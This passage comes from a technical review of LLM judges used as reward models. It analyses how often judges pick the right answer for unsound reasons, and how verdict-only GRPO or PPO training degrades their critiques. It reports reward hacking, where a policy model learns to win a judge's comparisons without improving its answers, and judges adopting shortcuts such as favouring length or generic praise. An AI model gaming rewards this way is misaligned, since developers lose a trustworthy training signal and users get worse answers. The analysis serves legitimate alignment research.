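Stronger models generally have lower rates, but size alone is a poor guide. GPT-OSS-120B has about the same rate as Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, though it has more than eight times as many parameters. Specialised judges aren't reliably sounder than general-purpose models. RRM-32B does worse than the general-purpose Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks. The model a judge is trained from also seems to matter. A second 32B version of RM-R1, built on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had a rate of 50.7% on HelpSteer3, compared with 32.9% for the version in the table.

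Every judge had a lower rate on RewardBench 2 than on HelpSteer3. Perhaps the losing answers in RewardBench 2 have more obvious faults, so a judge that picks the right answer has usually noticed the fault. RewardBench 2 originally had one good answer and three worse ones per request. Lai and colleagues split each set into three pairs and left out its section on ties.

### Extended reasoning usually helps the critique more than the verdict

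Four of the models appear in two versions, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The table shows their rates of unsound success without and with this extended reasoning.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5% → 11.7% | 10.3% → 3.4% | 19.6% → 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% → 12.5% | 9.4% → 5.1% | 14.5% → 8.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% → 34.9% | 27.4% → 19.3% | 44.8% → 33.7% |
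| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 29.5% | 13.9% → 18.9% | 24.0% → 26.2% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that reasoning markedly reduces unsound success, and it does for three of the four models. They don't discuss the exception, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose reasoning version did worse on this measure on every benchmark even though its verdicts were slightly more accurate. This may be because the model finds the deciding factor in its long reasoning but leaves it out of the critique that follows.

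GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern. Its reasoning version matched the labels less often than its chat version on all three benchmarks, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, but the reasoning version's critiques failed much less often. Someone choosing between the two on accuracy alone would pick the chat version, despite its poorer critiques.

### The best judges recover about 40% of the experts' reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured Rationale Consistency for 19 models. The best models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4, equivalent to matching fewer than two of the roughly four expert reasons per pair.

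o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 at similar accuracy. That must be a relative difference, since no judge scored much above 0.4. Its score means o3-mini typically recovered less than one full reason per pair. It was an outlier in all four subsets, so the earlier slogan example was not an isolated case. Gemini 3 Flash also scored much lower than Gemini 3 Pro at about the same accuracy. The ranking depends somewhat on the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on the creative-writing set.

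A Rationale Consistency score of 0.4 is compatible with the low failure rates that Lai and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro and for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, because a critique can pass their audit without covering the experts' smaller points. The score also includes pairs that the judge got wrong. If a judge is right on 80% of pairs and recovers none of the experts' reasons on the rest, a score of 0.4 means that it recovers half of their reasons when it is right.

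### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 26.1% in one study and 12.4% in another

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba report that 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 rested on unsound reasoning, while Lai and colleagues report 12.4%. The two teams measured different things.

The pass rule is probably the most important difference between the two audits. Under the Alibaba team's F1 rule, a critique can include the decisive fault and still fail for making too many other points. Extra points matter much less in the other audit. Gemini 3 Pro's merged references are also fuller than the raters' own comments, so they give the auditor a clearer idea of what decided the comparison.

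The judge's instructions also matter. Wang and colleagues asked for "a brief summary" of the reasoning, which may leave out a reason that the judge would have included in a longer critique. But brevity also helps the F1 score by limiting extra arguments. Finally, the auditors were different models, and only Gemini 3 Pro could see the request and both answers.

A small difference in strictness is enough to produce this gap. Suppose both teams had audited the same critiques, and the Alibaba audit rejected every critique that the other audit rejected. Rejecting about one in six of the remaining critiques would then raise the rate from 12.4% to 26.1%.

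The judges' verdicts also differed between the studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 82.1% in one and 78.4% in the other, and RRM-32B's was 79.4% and 74.7%. The teams must have used different prompts, settings or selections of pairs, so even the sets of correct verdicts differ.

No simple conversion would make the rates comparable. Halving the Alibaba team's figures would roughly work for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for RM-R1. The team found 44.2% for the 7B version built on a distilled DeepSeek model, while Lai and colleagues found 50.7% for the much more accurate 32B version. Comparing those two figures directly would make the smaller judge look sounder. A developer can use these rates to rank judges within a study, but not to compare judges across studies.

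### Some judges fail more often than luck can explain

Under the know-or-guess model, at most (1 − a)/a of a judge's correct verdicts come from coin flips, where a is the judge's accuracy. If a lucky verdict always came with a failing critique and no other verdict did, the audited rate would equal this prediction. The table compares the two using the rates from Lai and colleagues, with the audited rate first in each cell and the luck prediction second.

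| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59% / 34% | 37% / 13% | 62% / 54% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40% / 35% | 20% / 14% | 37% / 53% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 33% / 33% | 18% / 15% | 30% / 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat version | 25% / 32% | 14% / 11% | 24% / 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% / 28% | 5% / 11% | 8% / 43% |

On every benchmark, RRM-32B has more unsound successes than guessing would predict. For every 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, it made 253 errors, so coin flips can explain at most about 253 of its correct verdicts. The auditor failed the critiques for 441 correct verdicts, so at least 188 of those need another explanation. On RewardBench 2, where luck can explain little, the number is about 210 out of 325.

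The auditor could have been too strict, but it would have to be wrongly rejecting at least 38% of RRM-32B's sound critiques for the model's true rate on HelpSteer3 to be as low as 34%. The same auditor passed almost 88% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques and disagreed with people on only about 9% of the 53 critiques they checked. Those 53 came from Qwen3-14B, so the auditor could be harsher on RRM-32B's writing style, but it would have to be much harsher to reject that many sound critiques.

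The remaining possibilities are that RRM-32B relies on shortcuts, or that it decides well but explains its decisions badly. The audit can't distinguish between these, but editing the length or formatting of the answers would show whether the verdicts depend on those cues.

On HelpSteer3, RM-R1-Qwen-32B's audited rate of correct choices for poor reasons almost exactly matches the rate predicted from lucky guessing. But its audited rate on PPE-Preference is 22 points below the prediction, so the HelpSteer3 match doesn't establish that the judge always either knows the answer or guesses. Shortcuts can raise the audited rate while wrong labels inflate the prediction, and these effects may happen to cancel out on HelpSteer3.

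### Others fail less often than luck predicts

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is below the prediction on all three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the auditor failed 12.4% of the critiques, compared with the 28% expected from luck.

A lenient auditor could produce this result, but it would have to pass about 55% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsound critiques, even if it never rejected a sound one. In the check on 53 critiques, around 21 were probably unsound, and the auditor disagreed with people on about five. Even if all five were unsound critiques that it passed, it would have passed only about a quarter of the unsound ones.

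Wrong or debatable labels are a more plausible explanation for much of the gap. With the earlier correction for wrong labels, the luck prediction would equal Gemini 2.5 Pro's audited rate if about 6% of labels were wrong on RewardBench 2, 15% on HelpSteer3 and 28% on PPE-Preference.

That order fits how the benchmarks got their labels. According to Wang and colleagues, RewardBench 2 combines checkable answers with judgments by people and models, HelpSteer3 uses the majority view of several raters, and each of PPE's human labels comes from one person. One person's preference between two decent answers may not be wrong, but another person could easily disagree.

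The other judges show the same pattern. The audited rate exceeds the luck prediction for 12 of the 16 judges on RewardBench 2, for seven on HelpSteer3, and for only one, RRM-32B, on PPE-Preference. Many of the judges' "errors" on PPE-Preference are probably disagreements with one person's taste. This is more likely than nearly all of the judges guessing less and explaining their choices better on that benchmark.

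*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) shows how a bad label can arise. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. The audit applied it to several benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, and then reviewed suspicious items. In one, a user asks the model to play a mountain climber at the summit of Everest and describe their emotions. The answer labeled as better begins by saying that, as an AI, it has no emotions. RewardBench's creators had paired a model ranked highly by general win rate with a much weaker one and marked the stronger model's answer as better. They checked the rankings by hand, but without a separate set of criteria for the content.

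A judge that rejects the refusal and gives a good reason is marked wrong, while one that praises the refusal for its honesty is marked right. This example is from the first RewardBench, which Lai and colleagues didn't use, so it shows how such labels come about but not how common they are in the three benchmarks here.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have been confidently wrong on some pairs. If all the HelpSteer3 labels are right, its low audited rate would mean it was misled on about 12% of the pairs and guessed at random on roughly 19%. The audit alone can't distinguish a misled judge from a wrong label, because the judge firmly disagrees with the label in both cases. Experts would have to review those pairs again without seeing the label or the verdict.

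The Alibaba team's results are a reason for caution about Gemini in particular. The team found rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1 7B. At the accuracies they measured, luck alone would produce 22%, 24% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is therefore slightly above the level expected from luck in their study and well below it in the other study. Their stricter pass rule could easily account for the excess. RM-R1 7B's rate is below the expected level even under that rule, perhaps because a weak judge's stock phrases sometimes match a short human comment.

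### Rates for newer judges

Most of the audited judges date from 2025, and newer research hasn't yet covered later general-purpose models. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues compared their trained judges with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. In November, *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same two models and Llama 3.1 70B as its general-purpose comparisons. It is therefore unknown how often the strongest judges of late 2026 choose correctly for poor reasons. The trend among the 2025 models suggests that the rates would be low, but DeepSeek-V3.2 shows that a newer or more deliberate version isn't always sounder.

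Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem persists at the level of single pairs. They collected eight judgments per pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. For about 3,000 pairs in their training data, all eight verdicts were correct, but the best and worst critiques differed in quality by more than a set threshold. Their method grades critiques on a scale instead of passing or failing them, so this count doesn't show how often judges choose correctly for poor reasons.

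A new audit would also have to define a poor reason. Chen and colleagues call a difference between two answers "material" if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning, or compliance with an explicit requirement. They treat length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the user asked for them. Read literally, this definition might exclude the warmth of the message to the user who froze during a presentation, and the critique that praised that warmth could fail. An audit of newer judges should therefore rerun a few of the 2025 models under the same rules, since otherwise a change in the rate could come from a change in the definition.

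## What does lucky success do to the reward signal?

When developers train a judge on verdicts alone, every correct verdict earns the same reward, however poor its critique. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba argue that lucky successes therefore add noise to the reward and make training less effective. They also warn that a judge could learn to write bad critiques. Developers can train for longer if noise only slows learning, but longer training makes the judge worse if the reward favours bad critiques.

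### The outcome reward as a test of soundness

The outcome reward is a crude test of the critique. Suppose a sound critique almost always leads to the correct verdict, while an unsound one does so with probability g. The average reward is then about 1 for sound critiques and g for unsound ones, a gap of about 1 − g. Training favours sound critiques only to the extent that this gap exists.

If the judge guesses whenever its critique is unsound, g is 1/2. The gap is half as large as it would be without luck, but sound critiques still get a higher reward on average. If the judge instead uses a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, that gives the right verdict on 90% of the training pairs, the gap shrinks to 0.1. If the shortcut always works in training, g is 1 and the gap disappears, so the judge gets the same reward whether it checks both answers carefully or uses the shortcut.

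Wrong labels shrink the gap further. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, a sound critique earns the reward only 90% of the time, while a guess still earns it half the time, so the gap is 0.4. The effect is worse if the wrong labels favour the answers a shortcut would pick. Suppose raters wrongly preferred the longer answer in 10% of pairs, and the longer answer is better in 90% of the others. A judge that always picks the longer answer matches 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 91% of the labels, while a judge that never makes a mistake matches 90%. The gap is now slightly negative, so the judge that picks by length earns more reward than the one that is always right.

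### One group of eight critiques

Both Alibaba teams, behind RM-NLHF and Rationale Consistency, train their judges with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a pairwise judge, one step of this reinforcement learning algorithm works like this:

1. The judge writes several critiques of the same pair of answers, each with a verdict.
2. Each critique gets the outcome reward, 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
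4. It makes the text of critiques with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a judge writes eight critiques of one pair. Four are sound and have correct verdicts. The other four are unsound and come with guesses, two of which are lucky. Six critiques get a reward of 1 and two get 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. The advantages are

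correct verdict: (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58

wrong verdict: (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73

The two lucky critiques get the same advantage as the four sound ones, 0.58. But the four unsound critiques, including the lucky ones, have an average advantage of (2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73)/4 = −0.58, which is 1.15 below the average for the sound ones. If the reward depended directly on soundness, the sound critiques would have an advantage of +1 and the unsound ones −1, a gap of 2. Luck therefore reduces the gap in advantage by about 42%. It halves the gap in reward, but dividing by a smaller standard deviation partly offsets this.

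Four guesses won't always include exactly two lucky ones. The table shows the other possibilities for the same group.

| Lucky verdicts among the four guesses | Chance | Advantage of a correct verdict | Advantage of a wrong verdict | Gap between sound and unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 25% | +0.77 | −1.29 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 38% | +0.58 | −1.73 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 25% | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.76 |
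| 4 | 6% | 0 | none | 0 |

In the last row, all eight verdicts are correct, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the group, even though four of the critiques are unsound. If the verdicts from those four critiques are guesses, all eight are correct in one group in 16, but if they come from a shortcut that always works, all eight are correct in every group.

Training can also reinforce a reliable shortcut in mixed groups. Suppose three critiques are sound, three use the shortcut, and two come with wrong guesses. The shortcut critiques each get an advantage of +0.58, the same as the sound ones. The version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues describe also averages over the length of each critique, so it reinforces each word of a short correct critique more strongly than each word of a long one. This could favour a quick remark about style over a careful check that earns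 the same reward.

A wrong label reverses the effect. In the original group, the four sound critiques would get a reward of 0 and two of the guesses would get 1, so the sound critiques' average advantage would be 1.15 lower than that of the unsound ones. On an easy pair, where seven of the eight verdicts might pick the better answer, a wrong label would give the only mistaken critique a large advantage of +2.65.

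Developers can't fix this by increasing the reward for a correct verdict. Awarding ten points instead of one would multiply both the differences and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages would stay the same.

### Guessing slows learning but doesn't reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where many such updates lead. Cai and colleagues had also analysed imperfect verifiers in 2025. Rad and colleagues divide a model's attempts into good and bad ones and let the checker make mistakes in both directions. J is the share of good attempts that earn the reward minus the share of bad attempts that do. This is Youden's J again, and it equals 1 − g if sound critiques always earn the reward. If p is the share of bad attempts, σ is the standard deviation of the reward and η is the learning rate, then

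rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

For the group of eight, J/σ is 0.5/0.433 = 1.15, the gap in the worked example. J determines the direction of learning because nothing else on the right-hand side can change the sign. Bad attempts die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. As long as J stays positive, noise affects how long training takes but not the end result.

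With half of the critiques unsound, guessing would slow progress to 58% of the speed with a perfect reward. Late in training, when few unsound critiques are left, the formula implies that reaching a given unsound share takes about 1.4 times as long. Failing to reward sound critiques, for example because of wrong labels, slows the final stage more. Training then has to run about ten times as long to cut the remaining unsound share to a tenth of its size, compared with about three times as long if sound critiques always earn the reward.

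Rad and colleagues tested the theory by using artificially corrupted rewards to train a small Qwen model to write Python programs. As predicted, the model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

When several kinds of attempt earn the reward equally often, the one that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. Rad and colleagues derive this for different correct solutions, but it should also apply to a shortcut that always works, because it earns the same reward as careful judging. If the judge initially uses the shortcut more often than it checks carefully, careful critiques could disappear even though the reward never penalises them.

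The theory also implies that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. If a judge never writes a sound critique of a certain kind of answer pair, the only critiques that can earn a reward on those pairs are unsound ones that reach the right verdict by luck.

### What happens when researchers flip labels at random

Researchers can easily add random label errors to test directly how much of this noise training can withstand. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary pairwise judge with 0%, 20% or 50% of its labels reversed. The table shows the judge's accuracy on RewardBench at each level.

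| Labels reversed | Before training | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 96 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

With 20% of labels reversed, the judge learned more slowly but caught up and finished slightly ahead, though the lead is within sampling error on a test of about 3,000 pairs. This fits the theory well, because a correct verdict earned the reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%, so J for verdicts was still 0.6. The gap between a sound critique and a guess was smaller, at 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

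With 50% reversed, J is zero and the theory predicts no systematic change, yet the judge lost nearly all of its skill within 32 steps. Random updates with no consistent direction can evidently still destroy an ability. The judge may also have started always naming the same position, which would score about 50% too.

Jian and colleagues' own judge, which scores each answer separately, reached a higher peak accuracy with 10–20% of labels reversed than with none. They suggest that mild noise makes the judge rely less on shortcuts. That is possible, but they measured only accuracy in this experiment, so we can't tell whether the judge relied less on shortcuts or wrote better critiques.

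Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, added noise at a later stage, when a judge's comparisons serve as rewards for an image generator. They reversed each comparison with a probability of 10%. The generator's score for following instructions rose from 61.3 to 69.5 after training with the original comparisons and to 67.9 with the noisy ones, so the noise removed about a fifth of the improvement.

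A reward model with a consistent bias did more damage in the same study. When the team trained the generator on scores from this model, HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but the images became oversaturated and the instruction-following score fell to 58.8, below where it started. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because HPSv2 scored images individually, and the team found that training is more stable when the reward comes from comparing images.

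Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, summarises two other studies that also suggest the pattern of reward errors matters more than their number. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lost little performance when up to 15% of the rewards were randomly wrong. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026), systematically rewarding wrong answers caused effects ranging from a plateau in training to a collapse, while random errors did not.

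### Models can improve even with random rewards

One finding seems to contradict the theory. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues first showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become much more accurate at mathematics when the rewards are random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards:

- A random reward is 1 with a probability of 50%, whatever the answer.
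- An inverted reward is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones.
- A majority-wrong reward is 1 if the answer matches a wrong answer that the model often gives.

J is 0 for the random reward and −1 for the inverted one, so neither should help.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes such results to contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. Training could then help it recall answers without teaching it any mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* offers a similar explanation and identifies particular layers where the model switches from reasoning to recall.

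Another explanation involves clipping, a limit that GRPO places on the size of each update. Zhang reports that Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to a bias in this limit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. In the paper's view, its training data didn't overlap with the model's earlier training data, so contamination may not explain every case.

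A judge's higher accuracy after training therefore doesn't prove that it learned anything from the labels. A developer can check by training a second copy of the judge with random rewards. Jian and colleagues' run with half of the labels reversed comes close to this test. Accuracy collapsed in that run, so the gains in the other two runs almost certainly came from the labels.

### Critiques got worse while verdicts improved

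Experiments with reversed labels measure verdicts, so they can't show what happens to critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues audited a judge's critiques before and after training it with an outcome reward alone. Its Rationale Consistency, the share of experts' reasons that it recovered, fell 16% on HelpSteer3-Atomic (from 0.251 to 0.211) and 30% on the creative-writing set (from 0.239 to 0.168).

During training, this judge earned nearly the same outcome rewards as another judge that was also rewarded for good reasons. But the first judge's score for its reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below the other judge's, a gap that the outcome rewards alone would not have revealed.

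The team had the model DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason. After training, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. More reasons concerned only style, and more contained claims that nobody could check against the answers. The judge had mostly cited specific evidence before training, such as the location of an error, but afterwards it more often wrote vague statements such as "the code has a logical error". Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge gave up careful checks because cues that were easier to use earned similar rewards.

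Some of the decline could come from a change in how the judge presents its reasons. The expert reasons in HelpSteer3-Atomic are all faults, so a judge that starts praising the winner instead of criticising the loser may match fewer of them, even if it detected the same difference. But the creative-writing lists also include strengths, and the judge's score fell even more on those lists.

Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in one of two judges. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone with PPO, an older algorithm that typically uses a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. In this table, "unsound" is the share of correct verdicts whose critique failed the audit.

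| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy | Unsound | Verdict and critique both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% | 44.5% → 40.1% |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% | 70.2% → 62.5% |
| 14B | PPE-Preference | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% | 41.1% → 35.6% |
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% | 39.5% → 40.4% |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% | 62.4% → 66.1% |
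| 8B | PPE-Preference | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% | 34.1% → 33.5% |

For every 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, the trained 14B judge gave 14 more correct verdicts than it did before training, but 44 fewer correct verdicts with sound critiques. Its critiques got worse on all three benchmarks, and the changes are too large to be sampling error.

The 8B results are mixed. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose enough that the judge gave more correct verdicts with sound critiques, even though the share with unsound critiques also rose slightly. The small changes on the other two benchmarks could easily be chance. Lai and colleagues describe the PPE-Preference result as better accuracy but worse reasoning, but the share of pairs where both the verdict and the critique were right fell by only 0.6 points.

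Before training, the 14B judge's unsound rates were 4 to 8 points lower than the 8B judge's. After training, the two judges were within about three points of each other on every benchmark, so the larger judge had lost most or all of its advantage. One might expect this if the reward did not encourage either judge to write better critiques than it needed to reach its verdicts. With only two judges, though, it could also be a coincidence.

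Wang and colleagues at Alibaba compared the vocabulary of two trained judges. The one trained on verdicts alone used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while the one whose reward also depended on its critiques used 4,436. The first judge relied more on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging". The comparison leaves out the judge before training, so we can't tell whether verdict-only training made the critiques more generic or just failed to make them more specific.

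Verdict-only training still raised that judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 60.0% to 71.3%. Under the know-or-guess model, the share of pairs it could judge without guessing rose from 20% to 43%. Lucky successes must have been common at the start, but they didn't prevent the judge from learning.

### Is the noise random or systematic?

If lucky guesses were the only problem, outcome-only training should gradually improve critiques, because sound ones would still earn more reward on average. Instead, critiques got worse in the 14B judge and in Wang, Liu and colleagues' judge, which lucky guesses alone don't explain.

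Lai and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of g, the probability that an unsound critique earns the reward. Suppose that every wrong verdict came with an unsound critique, which was almost always the case in the Alibaba audit. If a is the accuracy and F is the share of pairs with both verdict and critique right, then

g = (a − F)/(1 − F)

For the 14B judge on HelpSteer3, this gives (0.741 − 0.445)/(1 − 0.445) = 0.53 before training and 0.59 afterwards.

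| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.43 → 0.45 |
| 14B | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.41 → 0.47 |

If verdicts with unsound critiques were coin flips, they would match the label half the time, giving a value of 0.5. On RewardBench 2, both judges ended well above that. If each of these verdicts were either a coin flip or certain to match the label, about 36% would have to be certain to match. The values below 0.5 on PPE-Preference probably reflect its disputed labels, because this estimate counts a critique as unsound whenever its verdict disagrees with the label.

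The increase suggests that the judges learned shortcuts, or that they got better at recognising the stronger answer but not at explaining why it is stronger. In both cases, giving a good reason brings less of an advantage than it would if the judge were only guessing. On RewardBench 2, the estimated gap between sound and unsound critiques fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for the 8B judge and from 0.41 to 0.32 for the 14B judge.

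However, systematic errors aren't always harmful. Zhang trained small models to solve 250 short Python problems with two different sets of tests. One group had to pass the original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs every time. The other group had to pass about 100 additional tests per problem instead. After 400 steps, the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 points more accurate on new problems (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), even though the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs.

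One reason for the difference may be that a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually helps with only one problem, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model a general bad habit. A judge, however, can write "B is more detailed" about thousands of pairs. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during Zhang's training runs, whereas one-sided praise more than tripled in the judge that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained. Zhang's models were also small and the runs short, so longer training might still have done harm.

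The evidence therefore suggests that systematic noise is the main threat to critiques, while random luck mostly slows the judge's progress. A direct test would train two judges on verdicts alone and remove one suspected shortcut from the second judge's data, for example by lengthening worse answers until length no longer predicts the label. Both judges would have the same chance of a lucky guess. If the second judge's critiques declined less, the shortcut would explain at least part of the decline.

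## Do judges with sound critiques train better models?

If a judge picks good answers for bad reasons, a model trained on its verdicts could learn to satisfy those bad reasons. Lai and colleagues tested this with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differ by less than a point on all three benchmarks. But RRM-32B's correct verdicts come with failing critiques far more often than Qwen3-14B's, by 19 points on HelpSteer3.

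Each judge provided the reward for training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. For every request, the copy wrote an answer, and the judge compared it with one that another model, STEP3-VL-10B, had written in advance. The reward was 1 if the copy's answer won and −1 otherwise. It was also −1 if the copy's answer was longer than the prepared one by more than a set limit, which ranged from 60% for short answers to 40% for long ones.

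The reward rose steadily under both judges. The average score on tests of mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and general chat kept improving for the copy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed for the copy trained with RRM-32B. The second copy had learned to win RRM-32B's comparisons without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

Lucky verdicts alone probably didn't cause the collapse, since random errors in a reward usually slow learning without reversing it. RRM-32B also had more unsound successes than luck could explain, so a shortcut is a more plausible cause. Runaway length is unlikely because of the length limit. But Lai and colleagues don't report which features of the answers RRM-32B rewarded, so the link between its poor critiques and the collapse remains an inference.

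### Seven judges and one outlier

Lai and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-8B under five other judges: Qwen3-8B itself, versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B trained on verdicts alone, and versions of both trained with R-Align, whose reward also depends on the critique. Across all seven judges, the trained model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3, which is the share of pairs where the judge got both the verdict and the critique right. The correlation with the judge's accuracy was only 0.37.

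Seven judges are very few for a correlation. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both ends back. For n = 7, the margin on z is 0.98. The interval is 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. Fidelity therefore almost certainly goes with better training in this group, while accuracy could be anything from a misleading guide to a very good one. A direct test of the difference, which allows for both correlations coming from the same seven judges, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

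Most of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. The published correlations imply that its copy ended with an average of roughly 55, barely above the 53.9 that Qwen3-8B scored before training. The other six copies ended between 57.6 and 61.7. The table shows how the correlations change without RRM-32B.

| Benchmark for the judge | Fidelity, seven judges | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B | Accuracy, without RRM-32B |
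|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Fidelity still has the higher correlation on all three benchmarks, but accuracy is no longer a weak predictor. With six judges, the HelpSteer3 intervals are 0.31 to 0.99 for fidelity and 0.00 to 0.98 for accuracy, so the data can't show which is the better predictor.

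RRM-32B differs from the other six judges in more than its critiques. Those six have 8 or 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3 family, like the model they trained. RRM-32B comes from another team, which used a different starting model and different training data. Any of these differences could have contributed to the collapse.

Another problem is that the two R-Align judges, which trained the best models, were themselves rewarded in training for matching critiques by Gemini 3 Pro, and the fidelity score measures agreement with that same model's critiques. A high score may therefore mark judges that learned from a much stronger model, and that training could have improved their verdicts in ways the accuracy benchmarks don't capture.

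Small differences in fidelity didn't reliably predict how good the trained model would be. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 by 4.4 points, yet the model it trained as a judge averaged slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1. Each judge trained only one copy of the model, so a gap this small could be chance.

### Four ways to reward a good critique

Experiments that change the judge's training are better evidence than correlations across existing judges. Four teams trained judges to give good reasons as well as correct verdicts and compared them with judges trained on verdicts alone.

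Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, who developed RM-NLHF, add a bonus for sound critiques to the outcome reward. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct verdict, and 1 + λ for a correct verdict with a critique that passes the F1 test, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Output in the wrong format gets −1. The team gives no bonus for a passing critique with a wrong verdict, because the two almost never occurred together.

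The F1 test needs a human critique, but only 36,255 of the team's 164,062 training pairs had one. For the rest, a second model predicts the bonus. This model is a copy of the judge with a new final layer that outputs a number. At each training step, it first learns from the latest critiques of pairs with human comments, then estimates the reward for critiques of the other pairs. The judge receives any predicted amount above 1 as a bonus, again only if its verdict is right.

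The second model was necessary. When Wang and colleagues split HelpSteer3 in half and gave the bonus on only one half, the judge did worse than with no bonus. They attribute this to conflicting rewards, since the same kind of critique was rewarded differently depending on which half the pair was in.

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a score for the judge's reasons by the outcome reward, so the reward is zero for a wrong verdict and equals the reasons' score for a correct one. In training, they score the ordered list of reasons with average precision. For each reason that matches an expert's, they calculate the share of reasons up to that point that match, then add these shares and divide by the number of expert reasons.

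Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge gives five, three of which match. If the matches come first, the score is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If they come last, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. The judge therefore scores higher when it lists the experts' reasons first.

Lai and colleagues use the strictest rule. An R-Align judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and its critique passes the audit, and 0 otherwise.

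In the last section's example, a judge wrote eight critiques of one pair of answers. Four were sound, two were unsound with lucky verdicts, and two were unsound with wrong verdicts. The table shows the advantage GRPO would give each kind under each reward, assuming that λ is 1 and that average precision is 0.8 for sound critiques and 0.2 for lucky ones.

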